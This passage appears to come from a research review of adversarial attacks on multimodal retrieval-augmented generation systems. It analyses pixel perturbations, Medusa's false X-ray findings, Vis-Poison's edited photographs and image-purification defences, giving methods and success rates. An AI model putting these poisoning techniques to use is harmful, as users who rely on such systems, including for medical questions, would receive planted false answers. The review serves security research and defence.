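An end-to-end success rate of 12% doesn't show which stage failed more often. If either stage's success rate is zero, the end-to-end rate is zero regardless of the other. A useful experiment therefore replaces each model separately as well as both together.

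### Document pages on unseen models

Shereen and colleagues ran all of these tests, using three retrievers and three generators that form nine pairs. An image computed on CLIP and SmolVLM, for example, can go into a system with a new retriever (ColPali and SmolVLM), a new generator (CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL), or both (ColPali and Qwen2.5-VL). The table gives averages over the pairs. They measured similarity to the attacker's answer by forcing the image into the context on its own.

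| Attack | Models in the test | Ranked first | In top five | Similarity to attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | Both known | 76% | 98% | 0.87 |
| | New retriever | 0% | 0% | 0.85 |
| | New generator | 76% | 98% | 0.45 |
| | Both new | 0% | 0% | 0.46 |
| Universal | Both known | 32% | 40% | 0.91 |
| | New retriever | 0% | 0% | 0.91 |
| | New generator | 32% | 40% | −0.01 |
| | Both new | 0% | 0% | −0.01 |

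Neither half of the attack transferred. The high scores in the mixed rows all measure the model that the attacker already had. A retriever ranks the image the same way whichever generator comes after it, and a generator with the image forced into its context doesn't depend on the retriever. The 0.85 for a new retriever is therefore a white-box result for the generator and doesn't show transfer.

When an attack targets one question, an unaffected generator probably scores a similarity of about 0.46. The best single image scored only 0.56 when both models were new to the attack. In the universal attack, where the baseline is about zero, the best image scored 0.04.

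An attacker who knows only the retriever can't choose the answer but can still keep evidence from the generator. When the system retrieves only one page ($k=1$), an irrelevant page that ranks first displaces the correct one. Under the universal attack, CLIP ranked a relevant page first for between 2% and 4% of questions, down from 21%.

The one-question result covers 45 images, but they all target the same question and start from the same five pages, so the result may be specific to that question. The universal result has broader support. If the researchers tried every image on both of the other retrievers with all 20 test questions, it covers about 1,800 attempts, and no retriever ever ranked an image computed on another retriever in its top five. ColPali and GME resist universal images even when the attacker has white-box access, so their resistance to transferred images is unsurprising.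 CLIP's resistance is more informative because CLIP is easy to attack directly, but images computed on the other two retrievers still failed on it.

A further experiment found that attacks aimed at a yes-or-no verdict transferred between generators no better than attacks aimed at a full sentence. The researchers used each generator to judge whether a retrieved page was relevant to the question, and added a loss term to make the judge approve the malicious page. In the targeted attack, Qwen2.5-VL approved the page in every case when the image had been optimised on that model, but in only 1% of cases when it had been optimised on the other two. For InternVL3, the rates were 87% and 0%. SmolVLM approved 63% of the pages even without the extra loss term, and optimising on other judges didn't change this.

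### Optimising on every candidate at once

An attacker who doesn't know the target models may still have a list of likely ones. Shereen and colleagues therefore computed one image on all six models by adding up their losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{RAG}=\lambda_R\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}_R^{(E_i)}+\lambda_G\sum_{j}\mathcal{L}_G^{(\mathcal{G}_j)}.$$

Here $E_i$ are the retrievers and $\mathcal{G}_j$ the generators. If the system under attack uses models from this list, success isn't transfer, because the attacker had their gradients. It measures how well one image can serve several known models. For retrieval, the results were:

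| Retriever | Attack | Top 1, one pair of models | Top 1, all six | Top 5, one pair | Top 5, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | One question | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ColPali | One question | 40–60% | 40% | 80–100% | 60% |
| GME | One question | 60–80% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| CLIP | Universal | 90–98% | 7% | 99–100% | 33% |
| ColPali | Universal | 0% | 0% | 5–6% | 1% |
| GME | Universal | 0% | 0% | 13–19% | 4% |

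The generators differed even more. In the universal attack, Qwen2.5-VL still wrote something close to the refusal, with a similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, while InternVL3 scored 0.12 to 0.14 and SmolVLM 0.07 to 0.12. In the one-question attack, Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.74 to 0.81, SmolVLM 0.57 to 0.60, and InternVL3 0.47 to 0.53, which is about the baseline.

Joint optimisation inevitably loses some strength. In the idealised case where gradients are unrelated and equal in size, a joint step reduces each of six losses by $1/\sqrt6$, or 41%, of the amount a separate step would, compared with 71% for two losses. The number of steps stayed at 250, so more steps might recover some of the lost strength. The uneven results also suggest that a few losses dominated the sum, since the formula doesn't correct for the larger scale of ColPali's MaxSim. Weighting each model separately would test this.

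For the attacker, the alternative to a joint image is a guess. Someone who picks one of the nine pairs at random has the right retriever a third of the time, and the results above imply no retrieval success otherwise. The expected rates are:

| Attack | Strategy | Ranked first | In top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | Guess one pair | 25% | 33% |
| | Optimise on all six models | 47% | 60% |
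| Universal | Guess one pair | 11% | 13% |
| | Optimise on all six models | 2% | 13% |

The joint image clearly works better against one question, but for the universal attack it ranks first less often than it would by chance. An attacker who can add several pages could instead make a separate image for each of the nine pairs. Each image would be strong against its own pair and would rarely interfere with the others, because the images don't transfer between pairs. This remains untested, since Shereen and colleagues allowed only one image.

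When they instead excluded the target models from the optimisation, they had at most two retrievers and two generators left as surrogates. Success fell back to the level of the single-pair tests, with no retrieval in the top five and a similarity of 0.47 for one question and −0.01 for all questions.

### Unseen generators and ready-made noise

Luo and colleagues present BLIP-2 and LLaVA as black-box generators, and HV-Attack worsened the answers of both. But they computed the retrieval perturbation on the same retriever they attacked, so only the generator was new to the attack. Much of the damage also does not depend on transfer between generators, because passages on the wrong subject are poor evidence for any generator.

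A better test of transfer is hidden among their comparison methods. Two of these, the ready-made X-Transfer pattern and AnyAttack, use no gradients from the attacked system. AnyAttack generates its noise with a network that its authors had already trained. The retriever and the generator receive the same altered picture. The table gives the share of searches that found an answer and the generators' scores, in per cent:

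| Questions and retriever | Attack | Answer in top five | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA, CLIP off the shelf | None | 50.57 | 38.53 | |
| | AnyAttack | 50.12 | 37.94 | |
| | X-Transfer | 48.14 | 32.95 | |
| InfoSeek, SigLIP | None | 44.47 | 21.63 | 31.96 |
| | X-Transfer | 24.42 | 11.79 | 19.93 |
| InfoSeek, CLIP ViT-H | None | 43.26 | 20.41 | 29.77 |
| | AnyAttack | 32.68 | 16.16 | 22.96 |
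| | X-Transfer | 13.49 | 5.10 | 11.91 |

On InfoSeek with CLIP ViT-H, X-Transfer cut successful searches by about two thirds and BLIP-2's correct answers by about three quarters. This is the strongest evidence here that a single pixel pattern can disrupt both a retriever and a generator without access to either. However, Luo and colleagues don't list the models used to create the pattern, so one of the tested encoders may have been among them.

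The same pattern barely affected retrieval on OK-VQA. InfoSeek entries include pictures, while the OK-VQA passages are only text, so the query's picture probably affects InfoSeek scores more. The retrievers also differ, so this explanation is uncertain.

The paper doesn't test HV-Attack's own images on a second retriever. A realistic test would compute the images on the public CLIP model and try them on the fine-tuned one, since an operator's fine-tuned weights are usually private.

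### What Medusa's 90% refers to

*Medusa* claims in its summary an average success rate above 90% "across various generation models and retrievers under appropriate parameter configuration". Shang and colleagues tested 20 combinations of two tasks, two generators and five perturbation budgets. The average over the three retrievers exceeds 90% in only one combination, pneumonia reports written by LLaVA-Med at the largest budget (32/255), where it is 93%. No other combination averages more than 84%. Across both tasks and generators, the average is 48% at 2/255, 70% at 8/255 and 85% at 32/255.

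The target models appear to be unseen. The paper gives two accounts of its surrogates, but in both the attack uses no gradients from the target retriever. It uses none from the generators either, because the loss concerns only retrieval. The generators may have received the unaltered X-ray, in which case no perturbation had to transfer to them.

The averages hide large differences between retrievers. The next table compares Medusa with ENS, an older attack that averages gradients over several surrogates. Each number is an average over the two tasks and two generators:

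| Target retriever | ENS, 2/255 | Medusa, 2/255 | ENS, 8/255 | Medusa, 8/255 | ENS, 32/255 | Medusa, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-CLIP | 84.8% | 88.8% | 84.5% | 90.5% | 89.3% | 93.0% |
| BiomedCLIP | 27.3% | 39.8% | 29.0% | 63.0% | 26.5% | 87.3% |
| MONET | 4.5% | 15.3% | 3.0% | 55.8% | 3.0% | 76.0% |

On MONET and BiomedCLIP, Medusa's success rate rises with the perturbation budget and far exceeds that of ENS, which is good evidence of transfer. On PMC-CLIP, however, both attacks succeed almost as often at 2/255 as at 32/255, so nearly any change to the image may be enough. A random-noise control would settle this, but the paper reports none.

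ENS also doesn't target a particular false diagnosis, because Shang and colleagues adapted it only to move the X-ray's embedding away from the patient's true report. It still led to the "chosen" finding in about 85% of cases with PMC-CLIP, because half of the knowledge base describes the disease. If an attack moved the embedding to a random place, each of the five retrieved reports would have an even chance of describing the disease, and such reports would be the majority half of the time. Reaching a particular false diagnosis is therefore much easier here than getting one page out of a thousand into the top five.

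### False entries that need no transfer

Attacks on image-text entries often succeed on unseen models because every competent model interprets the caption and picture the same way. The version of Ha and colleagues' local attack that needs no model access creates the false entry without a surrogate model, so the entry has no model-specific features that could fail to transfer.

The version with optimised pixels was white-box for retrieval, because the system used the same CLIP model that the pixels were optimised on. The pixel changes had little effect on the reranker, which was not used in the optimisation.

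False captions alone can also transfer across retrievers. On MultimodalQA, CLIP, FLAVA and OpenCLIP retrieved Edemacu and Shokri's false captions about equally often, probably because a readable caption about the right subject scores well with most text encoders.

### The tests side by side

These results look contradictory only if "transfer" means the same thing in each. The table lists what each attacker optimised on and which models were new:

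| Attack | Optimised on | New in the test | Goal | Budget | Metric and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shereen and colleagues, single pair | One retriever and one generator | Both | Chosen answer to one question | 8/255 | Top five: 0%. Similarity with image forced into context: 0.46, about the baseline |
| Shereen and colleagues, several surrogates | At most two retrievers and two generators | Both | Chosen answer to one question | 8/255 | Top five: 0%. Similarity with image forced into context: 0.47 |
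| HV-Attack | The target retriever, plus ready-made noise | Generator | Any wrong answer | 8/255 on each of two pictures | Answer score, OK-VQA: 41.25 → 28.80 (BLIP-2, fine-tuned CLIP), 63.30 → 54.19 (LLaVA) |
| X-Transfer noise alone | Models not listed | Probably both | Any wrong answer | 8/255 | Answer score, InfoSeek with CLIP ViT-H: 20.41 → 5.10 (BLIP-2), 29.77 → 11.91 (LLaVA) |
| Medusa | Medical surrogates and a general CLIP model | Both | Chosen false finding | 2/255 to 32/255 | Reports with the finding: 44–93%, averaged over retrievers |
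| Ha and colleagues, no access | Nothing | Both | Chosen false answer | New picture and caption | Attacker's answer, MultimodalQA: 22–46% |
| Ha and colleagues, optimised | The target retriever | Generator and any reranker | Chosen false answer | New picture and caption, plus pixel changes | Attacker's answer, MultimodalQA: 38–57% |

### Why the results differ

The best-supported explanation is that readable content works across models where pixel patterns don't. Shereen and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on the same question, retrievers and generators. They optimised pixels, and they also asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to draw an image that a RAG system would retrieve and that would lead it to give the answer the attacker wants. The successful images contained text, which both retrievers and generators can read.

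Gemini's images reached the top five in every run on all three retrievers, while transferred pixel changes never did. But the answers scored only 0.40 to 0.55, about the same as the baseline. GPT-5's images reached the top five in only two of five runs on each retriever, but most of their answers scored between 0.63 and 0.88. The image generators' instructions named the target's models and data collection as well as the question, so the attacker knew more than "black-box" suggests, though an image generator can make little use of a model's name.

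With two unrelated questions and two different answers, the readable images did about as well as white-box pixel attacks on ColPali. They reached the top five in 68% of attempts on average and scored 0.71, while the pixel attacks reached it in 70% to 80% and scored 0.57 to 0.66. The readable images did not perform as well when one image had to serve more questions. They reached the top five in 8% of attempts for five related questions and never reached it in the universal attack.

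How well an attack transfers also depends on whether the attacker alters the query or a stored entry. Suppose a perturbation carries over to a new retriever only as a random shift of the embedding. If that shift puts a stored image at a random place in the ranking of 1,000 pages, the image has a 0.5% chance of reaching the top five. If a shifted query instead ranks the pages at random, the one correct page has only a 0.5% chance of staying in the top five, so the attack disrupts the search almost every time. This is consistent with the experiment on clouds in satellite images, where plain blurring changed nearly every search but almost never retrieved the kind of description the attacker wanted. No experiment has used the same perturbation method and models for both a query and a stored image.

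A related explanation is that disruption transfers more easily than an exact answer. The X-Transfer results support this, as do the attacks on photographs, where commercial models wrote a wrong description more often than the attacker's chosen one. Under the universal attack of Shereen and colleagues, new models' answers remained as similar to the correct ones as before, at 0.54. This does not contradict the explanation, because the altered page was irrelevant to the questions and the generator did not need it, even if the perturbation garbled it. Altering the relevant page instead would show whether disruption transfers in visual document RAG.

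The evidence on related encoders is weaker. Earlier results on LLaVA models and on photographs suggest that a perturbation transfers better if the surrogate and the target have similar encoders. In Medusa's experiments, attacks succeeded most often on PMC-CLIP and least often on MONET. The paper lists PMC-CLIP with the same type of image encoder (ViT-B/16) as three of the four surrogates, and MONET with a convolutional network. However, PMC-CLIP seems to be easy to fool with any perturbation, which could also explain the high success rate. The paper's list of encoders is also doubtful, since it gives a vision transformer as CLIP's text encoder and lists BiomedCLIP with ViT-L/14, whereas Microsoft's public release uses ViT-B/16.

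Shereen and colleagues tested transfer between three very different retrievers, which is a hard test. They didn't try an image on a closely related model, such as another CLIP model or an earlier version of ColPali. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the risk to an operator who uses a lightly modified public model.

Their attack also lacked most of the techniques that help perturbations transfer. It used plain PGD without momentum or random resizing, and at most two surrogates of each kind when the target was new. Extra surrogates greatly improved M-Attack on photographs, and Medusa, which used both momentum and several surrogates, did far better than ENS on the harder retrievers. A stronger attack might therefore transfer between page systems where this one did not.

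Existing experiments don't yet establish that attacks using photographs transfer better than attacks using document pages. The positive results come from photographs and X-rays and the negative ones from pages, but the experiments also differ in their goals, models and optimisation methods. There are good reasons to expect a difference, such as the higher resolution needed to read print. A fair test would apply the same attack to a collection of photographs and a collection of pages, with the same retrievers and generators.

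### Commercial models

Shereen and colleagues used only open-weight models and left closed ones to future work. The generators that Shang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues attacked are also open. Two related kinds of experiment used commercial models. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 as generators in a medical system with poisoned entries. Both models lost accuracy, but the false claims were in the text of the reports. The attacks on photographs altered only pixels and changed what GPT-5.4 and other commercial models described, but they did not include a retrieval step.

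Neither experiment tests the full attack on visual document RAG, in which an unseen retriever has to select an altered page and the page then has to make a commercial model write a false answer. All of these researchers also built their own pipelines. A deployed product may resize or compress a page before storing it, and an operator can change the embedding model without notice. If the results on unseen retrievers hold, a pixel perturbation computed for the old model would be useless against the new one.

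## Images changed in meaning, without gradients

An attacker can change what an image shows instead of hiding a pattern in its pixels. For example, they can take a photograph of a pub with red downspouts, recolor the downspouts black, and add the edited image to the knowledge base. The change is visible, but only someone who knows the pub can tell that it is false. The attack works when the model interprets the image correctly, so the attacker needs neither gradients nor a surrogate model.

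Liang and colleagues automated this approach in Vis-Poison, a targeted attack that makes one picture for each question. The attacker knows the question and its correct answer in advance, but has no access to the system's models and can't change any text stored with the picture.

### Planning, editing and checking

The attacker starts with a real photograph that answers the question, for example from an encyclopedia page, and chooses a false answer $a^*$. The attacker then edits the photograph, which keeps most of the features that make it match the question. Generating a new image would be simpler, but the generator may lose fine details. For example, a request for a blue-chinned sapphire might produce a generic blue bird.

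Three models then do the work:

1. The *planner*, a vision-language model, looks at the question, the false answer and the picture. It describes the smallest edit that would make the false answer true. The edit may change lettering on an existing sign but may not add captions or floating words.
2. The *editor*, an image-editing model, carries out the instruction.
3. The *verifier*, another vision-language model, checks whether the new picture clearly supports the false answer. If it doesn't, the verifier's explanation goes back to the planner for another round.

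For a question $q$ and an original picture $I$, one round is

$$p=M_{\text{plan}}(q,a^*,I,f),\qquad \tilde I=M_{\text{edit}}(I,p),\qquad (v,f')=M_{\text{verify}}(q,a^*,\tilde I).$$

Here $p$ is the editing instruction, $f$ is the feedback from the previous round, $v$ is 1 if the verifier accepts the picture $\tilde I$ and 0 if not, and $f'$ is the new feedback. The procedure doesn't use the target's retriever or generator.

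Liang and colleagues ran the method on a single consumer graphics card, an RTX 4090. Gemma 4-31B generated the false answers and served as both planner and verifier, and FLUX.2 [klein] 9B edited the images. They allowed only one round, so the planner never received feedback. The verifier accepted images for 4,416 of 6,046 questions, or 73%.

In a smaller test with 180 questions, replacing the planner with a fixed instruction lowered the share of pictures the verifier accepted from 74.4% to 58.3%. With the planner, GPT-5.4 gave the attacker's answer for about 99 of the 134 accepted pictures, but for only about 9 of the 46 rejected ones.

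### Why a caption can miss the edit

A caption summarises a whole picture, while a question may concern one small part of it. A caption for a photograph of a rooster will probably mention the bird and its surroundings, but not how many toes it has. If an attacker adds a toe, the caption can stay the same, and a search that compares questions with captions will rank the picture as before. But a user who asks how many toes a rooster has needs the detail the attacker changed.

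Liang and colleagues illustrate this with attention maps from Qwen3-VL-4B. The model's attention spread over the whole scene when it captioned the rooster picture but concentrated on the feet when it counted the toes. Beyond this single example, they compared the embeddings of 180 pairs of original and edited pictures, and of their captions. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) was below 0.2 for 98.9% of the picture pairs and 88.3% of the caption pairs.

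Captions sometimes reveal the edit. An automatic fact check flagged about 23% of them, and replacing the main object in a picture is much more likely to show up in the caption than a small change such as an extra toe. Shared-embedding retrieval has no caption that could reveal the edit, and the edited picture only has to stay close enough to the question in the embedding space.

### Results with six generators

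The main test used 1,260 of the accepted pictures, 140 for each of nine types of edit. Liang and colleagues placed them among everyday photographs from COCO or Flickr30k, in knowledge bases of 1,000, 10,000 and 30,000 images. They tested caption-based retrieval with nine captioning models and shared-embedding retrieval with three retrievers. The system retrieved one image per query.

In collections of 30,000 images, the poisoned image ranked first for 57% to 88% of questions in caption-based retrieval and for 67% to 88% in shared-embedding retrieval. With CLIP and COCO photographs, the rate fell as the collection grew, from 88.65% for 1,000 images to 74.60% for 10,000 and 66.75% for 30,000.

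The table shows each generator's results as percentages. The end-to-end ranges cover both retrieval designs and both collections of 30,000 images. In the columns for genuine and poisoned pictures, the generator received the picture directly, without a search.

| Generator | Correct without a picture | Correct with the genuine picture | Attacker's answer with the poisoned picture | End-to-end success |
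|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.1 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 40.71–61.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 70.1 | 40.95–62.62 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.9 | 87.1 | 69.6 | 40.16–62.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.3 | 75.6 | 68.7 | 40.56–61.19 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45.0 | 86.1 | 73.1 | 42.94–65.40 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 54.0 | 82.9 | 68.1 | 40.56–60.79 |

The generators would have given few of the attacker's answers without the edits. With the genuine pictures, they answered 83.6% of questions correctly on average, so at most 16.4% of their answers could have matched the attacker's. The edits therefore account for at least 53 percentage points of the poisoned pictures' 69.8% average success rate.

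The figures also fit the product rule for retrieval and generation: CLIP's retrieval rate of 66.75% on COCO times Claude Sonnet 4.6's generation rate of 69.5% gives 46.4%, and the reported end-to-end rate is 46.35%. At these rates, CLIP retrieved 841 of the 1,260 pictures, and Claude gave the attacker's answer for 584 of those, or about 70%. If Claude had been given the 419 pictures that CLIP missed, it would have given the attacker's answer for about 292, which is also about 70%. Whether CLIP retrieved a picture therefore had almost nothing to do with whether the edit worked on Claude.

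The collections probably make retrieval too easy. The questions are about particular birds, coins, paintings and buildings, while COCO and Flickr30k mostly show everyday scenes, so few other images show the same subject. Liang and colleagues also don't mention adding the original photograph to the collection. A real knowledge base might well contain it, and its embedding would be very close to the edited copy's. If each version outranked the other about half the time, the attack's retrieval rate at $k=1$ would fall by roughly half.

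The percentages also leave out questions for which the verifier rejected the picture. Counting these as failures would lower the end-to-end range from 40–65% to roughly 29–48%. Liang and colleagues justify the exclusion by noting that the attacker makes the pictures offline and can discard bad ones. This is reasonable if the attacker only needs some false answer to spread, but not if the attacker needs a false answer to a particular question. More rounds of editing would probably rescue some of the rejected pictures.

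Gemma 4-31B generated the attacker's answers, approved the pictures, and judged whether the generators' answers matched the attacker's, so an error in interpreting a question could recur at every stage. Liang and colleagues compared its judgments with those of human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 for judging the answers and 0.73 for approving the pictures. The answer scores are therefore fairly trustworthy, but some approved pictures probably didn't show the false fact clearly.

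The generators received one picture and no text, which favors the attack. In a smaller test, adding two more retrieved pictures lowered the generation success rate by about seven points. Genuine text may protect models much more, judging by the benchmark in *Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026). It gave models text passages with a picture and tested eight image conditions. One used a genuine picture, and the other seven included edits that changed the picture's meaning, false text printed in the picture and adversarial patches.

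With genuine text, GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 0.908 across all eight image conditions, on a scale where 1 means trusted evidence fully supports the answer. Even if the genuine pictures scored 1, the other seven conditions must have averaged at least 0.89. With false text, the average fell to 0.490. However, text could answer most of these questions, such as requests for a biography, so the pictures had less influence than they would on a question about a bird's beak.

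### When the generator already knows the answer

A false picture might succeed only because the model has nothing else to go on. To test this, Liang and colleagues first asked each generator the question without a picture. They then computed the *poison override rate*, the share of correctly answered questions for which the poisoned picture changed the answer to the attacker's:

$$\mathrm{POR}=P\big(\text{attacker's answer with the picture}\mid\text{correct answer without it}\big).$$

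The rate averaged 62.4% over the six generators, ranging from 59.6% for Llama 4 Maverick to 65.1% for Kimi-K2.6. This is the rate when the generator receives the picture. If retrieval is equally likely for known and unknown facts, the end-to-end rate for known facts would be about 36% to 55% with 30,000 images.

The corresponding rate for questions that the generators got wrong unaided, the *poison induction rate*, follows from the averages. The generators knew 49.3% of the answers and gave the attacker's answer to 69.8% of all questions, so

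$$0.698\approx0.493\times0.624+0.507\times\mathrm{PIR},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \mathrm{PIR}\approx0.77.$$

Knowing the answer thus lowered the attack's success by only about 15 percentage points.

However, a model that answers correctly without a picture may be guessing. One question asks whether an 1849 coin has an odd or even number of stars, so a guess will be right half the time. Such guesses are probably easier to overturn than real knowledge. Consistent with this, the override rate was 69.1% on questions that two other models had both answered wrongly without a picture, and 60.6% on questions that both had answered correctly.

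The generators were also instructed to answer from the retrieved image, so some of the overriding is simply compliance. The wording of a question can have the same effect. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) introduced pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) used 469 of these and asked either what colour the object is "here" or what colour it "usually" is. In the cases selected for analysis, models named the false colour when the question said "here" and the normal colour when it said "usually". These cases show that wording can decide the answer, but they can't show how often it does because they were selected.

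Most users of a RAG system want to know what is usually true, but the instruction to rely on the retrieved picture makes their question about what the picture shows.

Models also tend to follow pictures when the text suggests something else. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, paired absurd pictures with unfinished sentences that have an obvious ending. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun. Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a 78% probability as the next word. With it, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%. Across more than 430 such pictures, the usual ending beat the pictured one only 27% of the time for LLaVA-NeXT and 24% for Gemma 3. These models are older and smaller than the ones Liang and colleagues attacked, but they show the same tendency.

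### Which edits work

The success of an edit depended far more on its type than on the generator. The table gives the share of poisoned pictures that produced the attacker's answer, averaged over the six generators:

| Type of edit | Example (true → false) | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Downspouts of a pub: red → black | 86.9% |
| Replacement | Object in a Rembrandt self-portrait: book → sword | 83.0% |
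| Sign | Name on a sign in Bourbon Street | 78.6% |
| Surface | Mark on a mantis: spiral → star | 76.3% |
| Person | Medallists with facial hair: two → three | 74.0% |
| Shape | Tail of a motmot, a bird: longer → shorter than its body | 59.2% |
| Scene | Lighting of an arch: from the base → from the top | 58.7% |
| Count | Stars on a coin: odd → even number | 58.0% |
| Layout | Clock on a station: top middle → far left | 53.9% |

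Liang and colleagues suggest that the weaker edits require models to reason precisely about space, number or structure. A model that can't count the stars on a coin can't pick up a false number from the edited image. If so, models that perceive these details more accurately would be easier to fool with these edits. Poor editing could also explain the low success rates, because adding one star to a ring of stars is harder than repainting a pipe, and the verifier may have missed some failed edits.

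The main test used equal numbers of each type of edit, but colour edits make up almost a quarter of the 4,416 accepted pictures. Weighting each type by its share of those pictures raises the average generation success rate from 69.8% to 73.0%, so the balanced test slightly understates how well a typical accepted picture works.

### Pictures drawn by a general-purpose model

Vis-Poison edits a photograph, while Shereen and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash generate new images. For a single question, most of these images either ranked high or changed the answer, but a few did both. One from GPT-5 ranked first with GME, and SmolVLM's answer then had a similarity of 0.87 to the attacker's. The average rates don't show how often an image did both, since the GPT-5 images that ranked high weren't necessarily the ones that changed the answer.

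When one image targeted two unrelated questions, it usually ranked first in about half of the attempts. The two published examples each ranked first for one of their questions and in the top five for both. In a system with $k=1$, such an image would change only one of the two answers.

It isn't surprising that these images failed in the universal attack, because no readable content is relevant to every question a user might ask. Pixel perturbations exploited a region of CLIP's embedding space that is close to all questions, and an image generator has no direct way to find that region.

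The images did almost as badly with five related questions, but the target answer had changed too. The image had to support a false fact when there were one or two questions, but with more it had to produce a refusal, which isn't a fact that a picture can show. The experiments therefore don't separate the effect of more questions from that of a different target. A fairer test would use a false fact that answers five related questions, such as the wrong owner of a company.

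*QuISE* (2026) tested how misleading words added to photographs affect a model's answers. It compared changes to the look of the words, such as blurring, rotating or shrinking them, with changes to their meaning, such as replacing "pen" with "object". On 600 pairs of pictures and questions, the meaning of the words was the main cause of the wrong answers. Text should therefore survive resizing and compression better than pixel noise does, at least while it stays legible. The study gave the pictures directly to two models, so it doesn't cover retrieval.

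### What transfer means for visible content

Vis-Poison transfers very well by the definition used for pixel perturbations. Gemma and FLUX made the pictures without involving any of the six generators, and the attack's success rates on those generators differ by only five percentage points. Transfer means something different here, though, because a false picture works on two models if both can see what it shows and accept it as evidence, which their developers want them to do with genuine pictures. A pixel perturbation transfers if the two models share a weakness that the attacker found on one of them.

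The two attacks therefore fail for different reasons. Replacing the retriever can defeat a perturbation computed for the old one, but it gives little protection against a photograph that resembles the subject. A false picture fails if the model misinterprets it, relies more on its own knowledge, or is also given better evidence.

There is also no white-box result to use as a baseline for measuring the loss in transfer. The closest equivalent is the verifier, which by design approved every picture in the test, while the generators gave the attacker's answer for about 70% of them. This comparison is uneven because the verifier only had to confirm an answer it was given, whereas the generators had to produce it themselves.

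For the same reason, Vis-Poison's 40% to 65% can't be compared directly with the 0% retrieval rate of transferred noise in visual document RAG. The noise attack started with an irrelevant page, could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, and had to outrank the correct page and many others on the same subject. Vis-Poison started with a relevant picture, had no pixel limit, and competed mostly with unrelated photographs. Its results also exclude rejected pictures and use a yes-or-no judgment of the answer, whereas Shereen and colleagues report an average similarity.

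Noise is meant to be invisible and leaves the picture's meaning intact, while Vis-Poison makes a visible change and relies on viewers not knowing that it is false. A fair comparison would test both attacks on the same questions and the same collection, including the genuine pictures, and count every attempt. It would also need two groups of human viewers, one that knows the subject and one that doesn't.

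## Defending the input image and the image encoder

An operator can try to remove a perturbation before the models process the image, reject images that appear manipulated, or switch to an image encoder that small pixel changes barely affect. Removal works only if the perturbation is more fragile than the image's useful content, and detection works only if manipulation leaves a trace that genuine images lack. An encoder trained to resist perturbations helps mainly against those within about the same size limit as the ones used in its training.

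An attacker who knows about a defence can include it when computing the adversarial image, which is called an adaptive attack. A defence tested only on images computed without it may look stronger than it is.

### Compressing, resizing and purifying the image

JPEG compression represents each small block of a picture as a mixture of smooth and rapidly changing patterns, then rounds the amount of each pattern, most coarsely for the rapid ones. This removes part of a noisy perturbation without visibly changing the picture. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels and moves the edges of the encoder's patches.

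*Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (Zhao, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on vision-language models that review scientific papers. The attacks altered figures to raise the models' ratings. The table shows the rise in the sum of eight ratings, each from 1 to 10, averaged over three models. Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, and the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest overall change that works.

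| Attack | No processing | Resizing | JPEG | Resizing and JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 12.19 | 10.84 | 9.97 | 8.91 |
| Auto-PGD | 13.60 | 12.08 | 11.12 | 9.86 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 9.64 | 8.71 | 7.93 | 7.02 |

Resizing and JPEG compression together removed about 27% of each attack's effect. The two steps seem to act almost independently, since resizing alone left 89% of PGD's effect and JPEG alone left 82%, and multiplying these gives the 73% that survived both. The attackers didn't recompute their images to survive the processing, so 27% probably overstates the protection.

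These models received the figures directly, without a search. In a RAG system, a loss of this size could matter more, because the image also has to rank in the top $k$. Suppose a perturbation raises an irrelevant page's score from 0.30 to 0.65, and the best genuine page scores 0.60. If 73% of the increase remains, the poisoned page scores 0.56 and no longer ranks first. But if the perturbation had raised the score to 0.75, the poisoned page would still score 0.63 and rank first.

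Shang and colleagues tested Medusa, their attack on X-rays in users' questions, against four defences in a complete RAG system:

- *Random resizing and padding* changes the size of the picture by a random amount and fills the rest of the frame, so the attacker can't predict where each pixel will end up.
- *Bit-depth reduction* allows fewer levels for each colour value, for example 16 instead of 256.
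- *ComDefend* uses a trained network to compress the picture and reconstruct it without the fine noise.
- *DiffPure* adds random noise to the picture and then has a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise, restore it.

The table shows how often the system still reported the false pneumonia finding with each defence in place:

| Defence | LLaVA-Med | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 52% | 51% |
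| Bit-depth reduction | 55% | 51% |
| ComDefend | 57% | 44% |
| DiffPure | 43% | 39% |

Shang and colleagues don't state which retriever or budget these figures refer to, so the benefit of each defence is uncertain. If the figures are averages over the three retrievers at 8/255, the undefended rates of false findings were 76% and 70%, and DiffPure lowered them by about 30 percentage points. If the figures refer only to the BiomedCLIP retriever, the undefended rates were 66% and 57%, and DiffPure lowered them by about 20 points.

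The tests also did not include unaltered X-rays put through the same defences. The system had judged all 100 test X-rays normal before the attack, but blurring or reconstructing an X-ray could by itself cause false findings or hide real ones. Even without a defence or an attack, the system's accuracy on the pneumonia task was only 70% to 85%, depending on the models.

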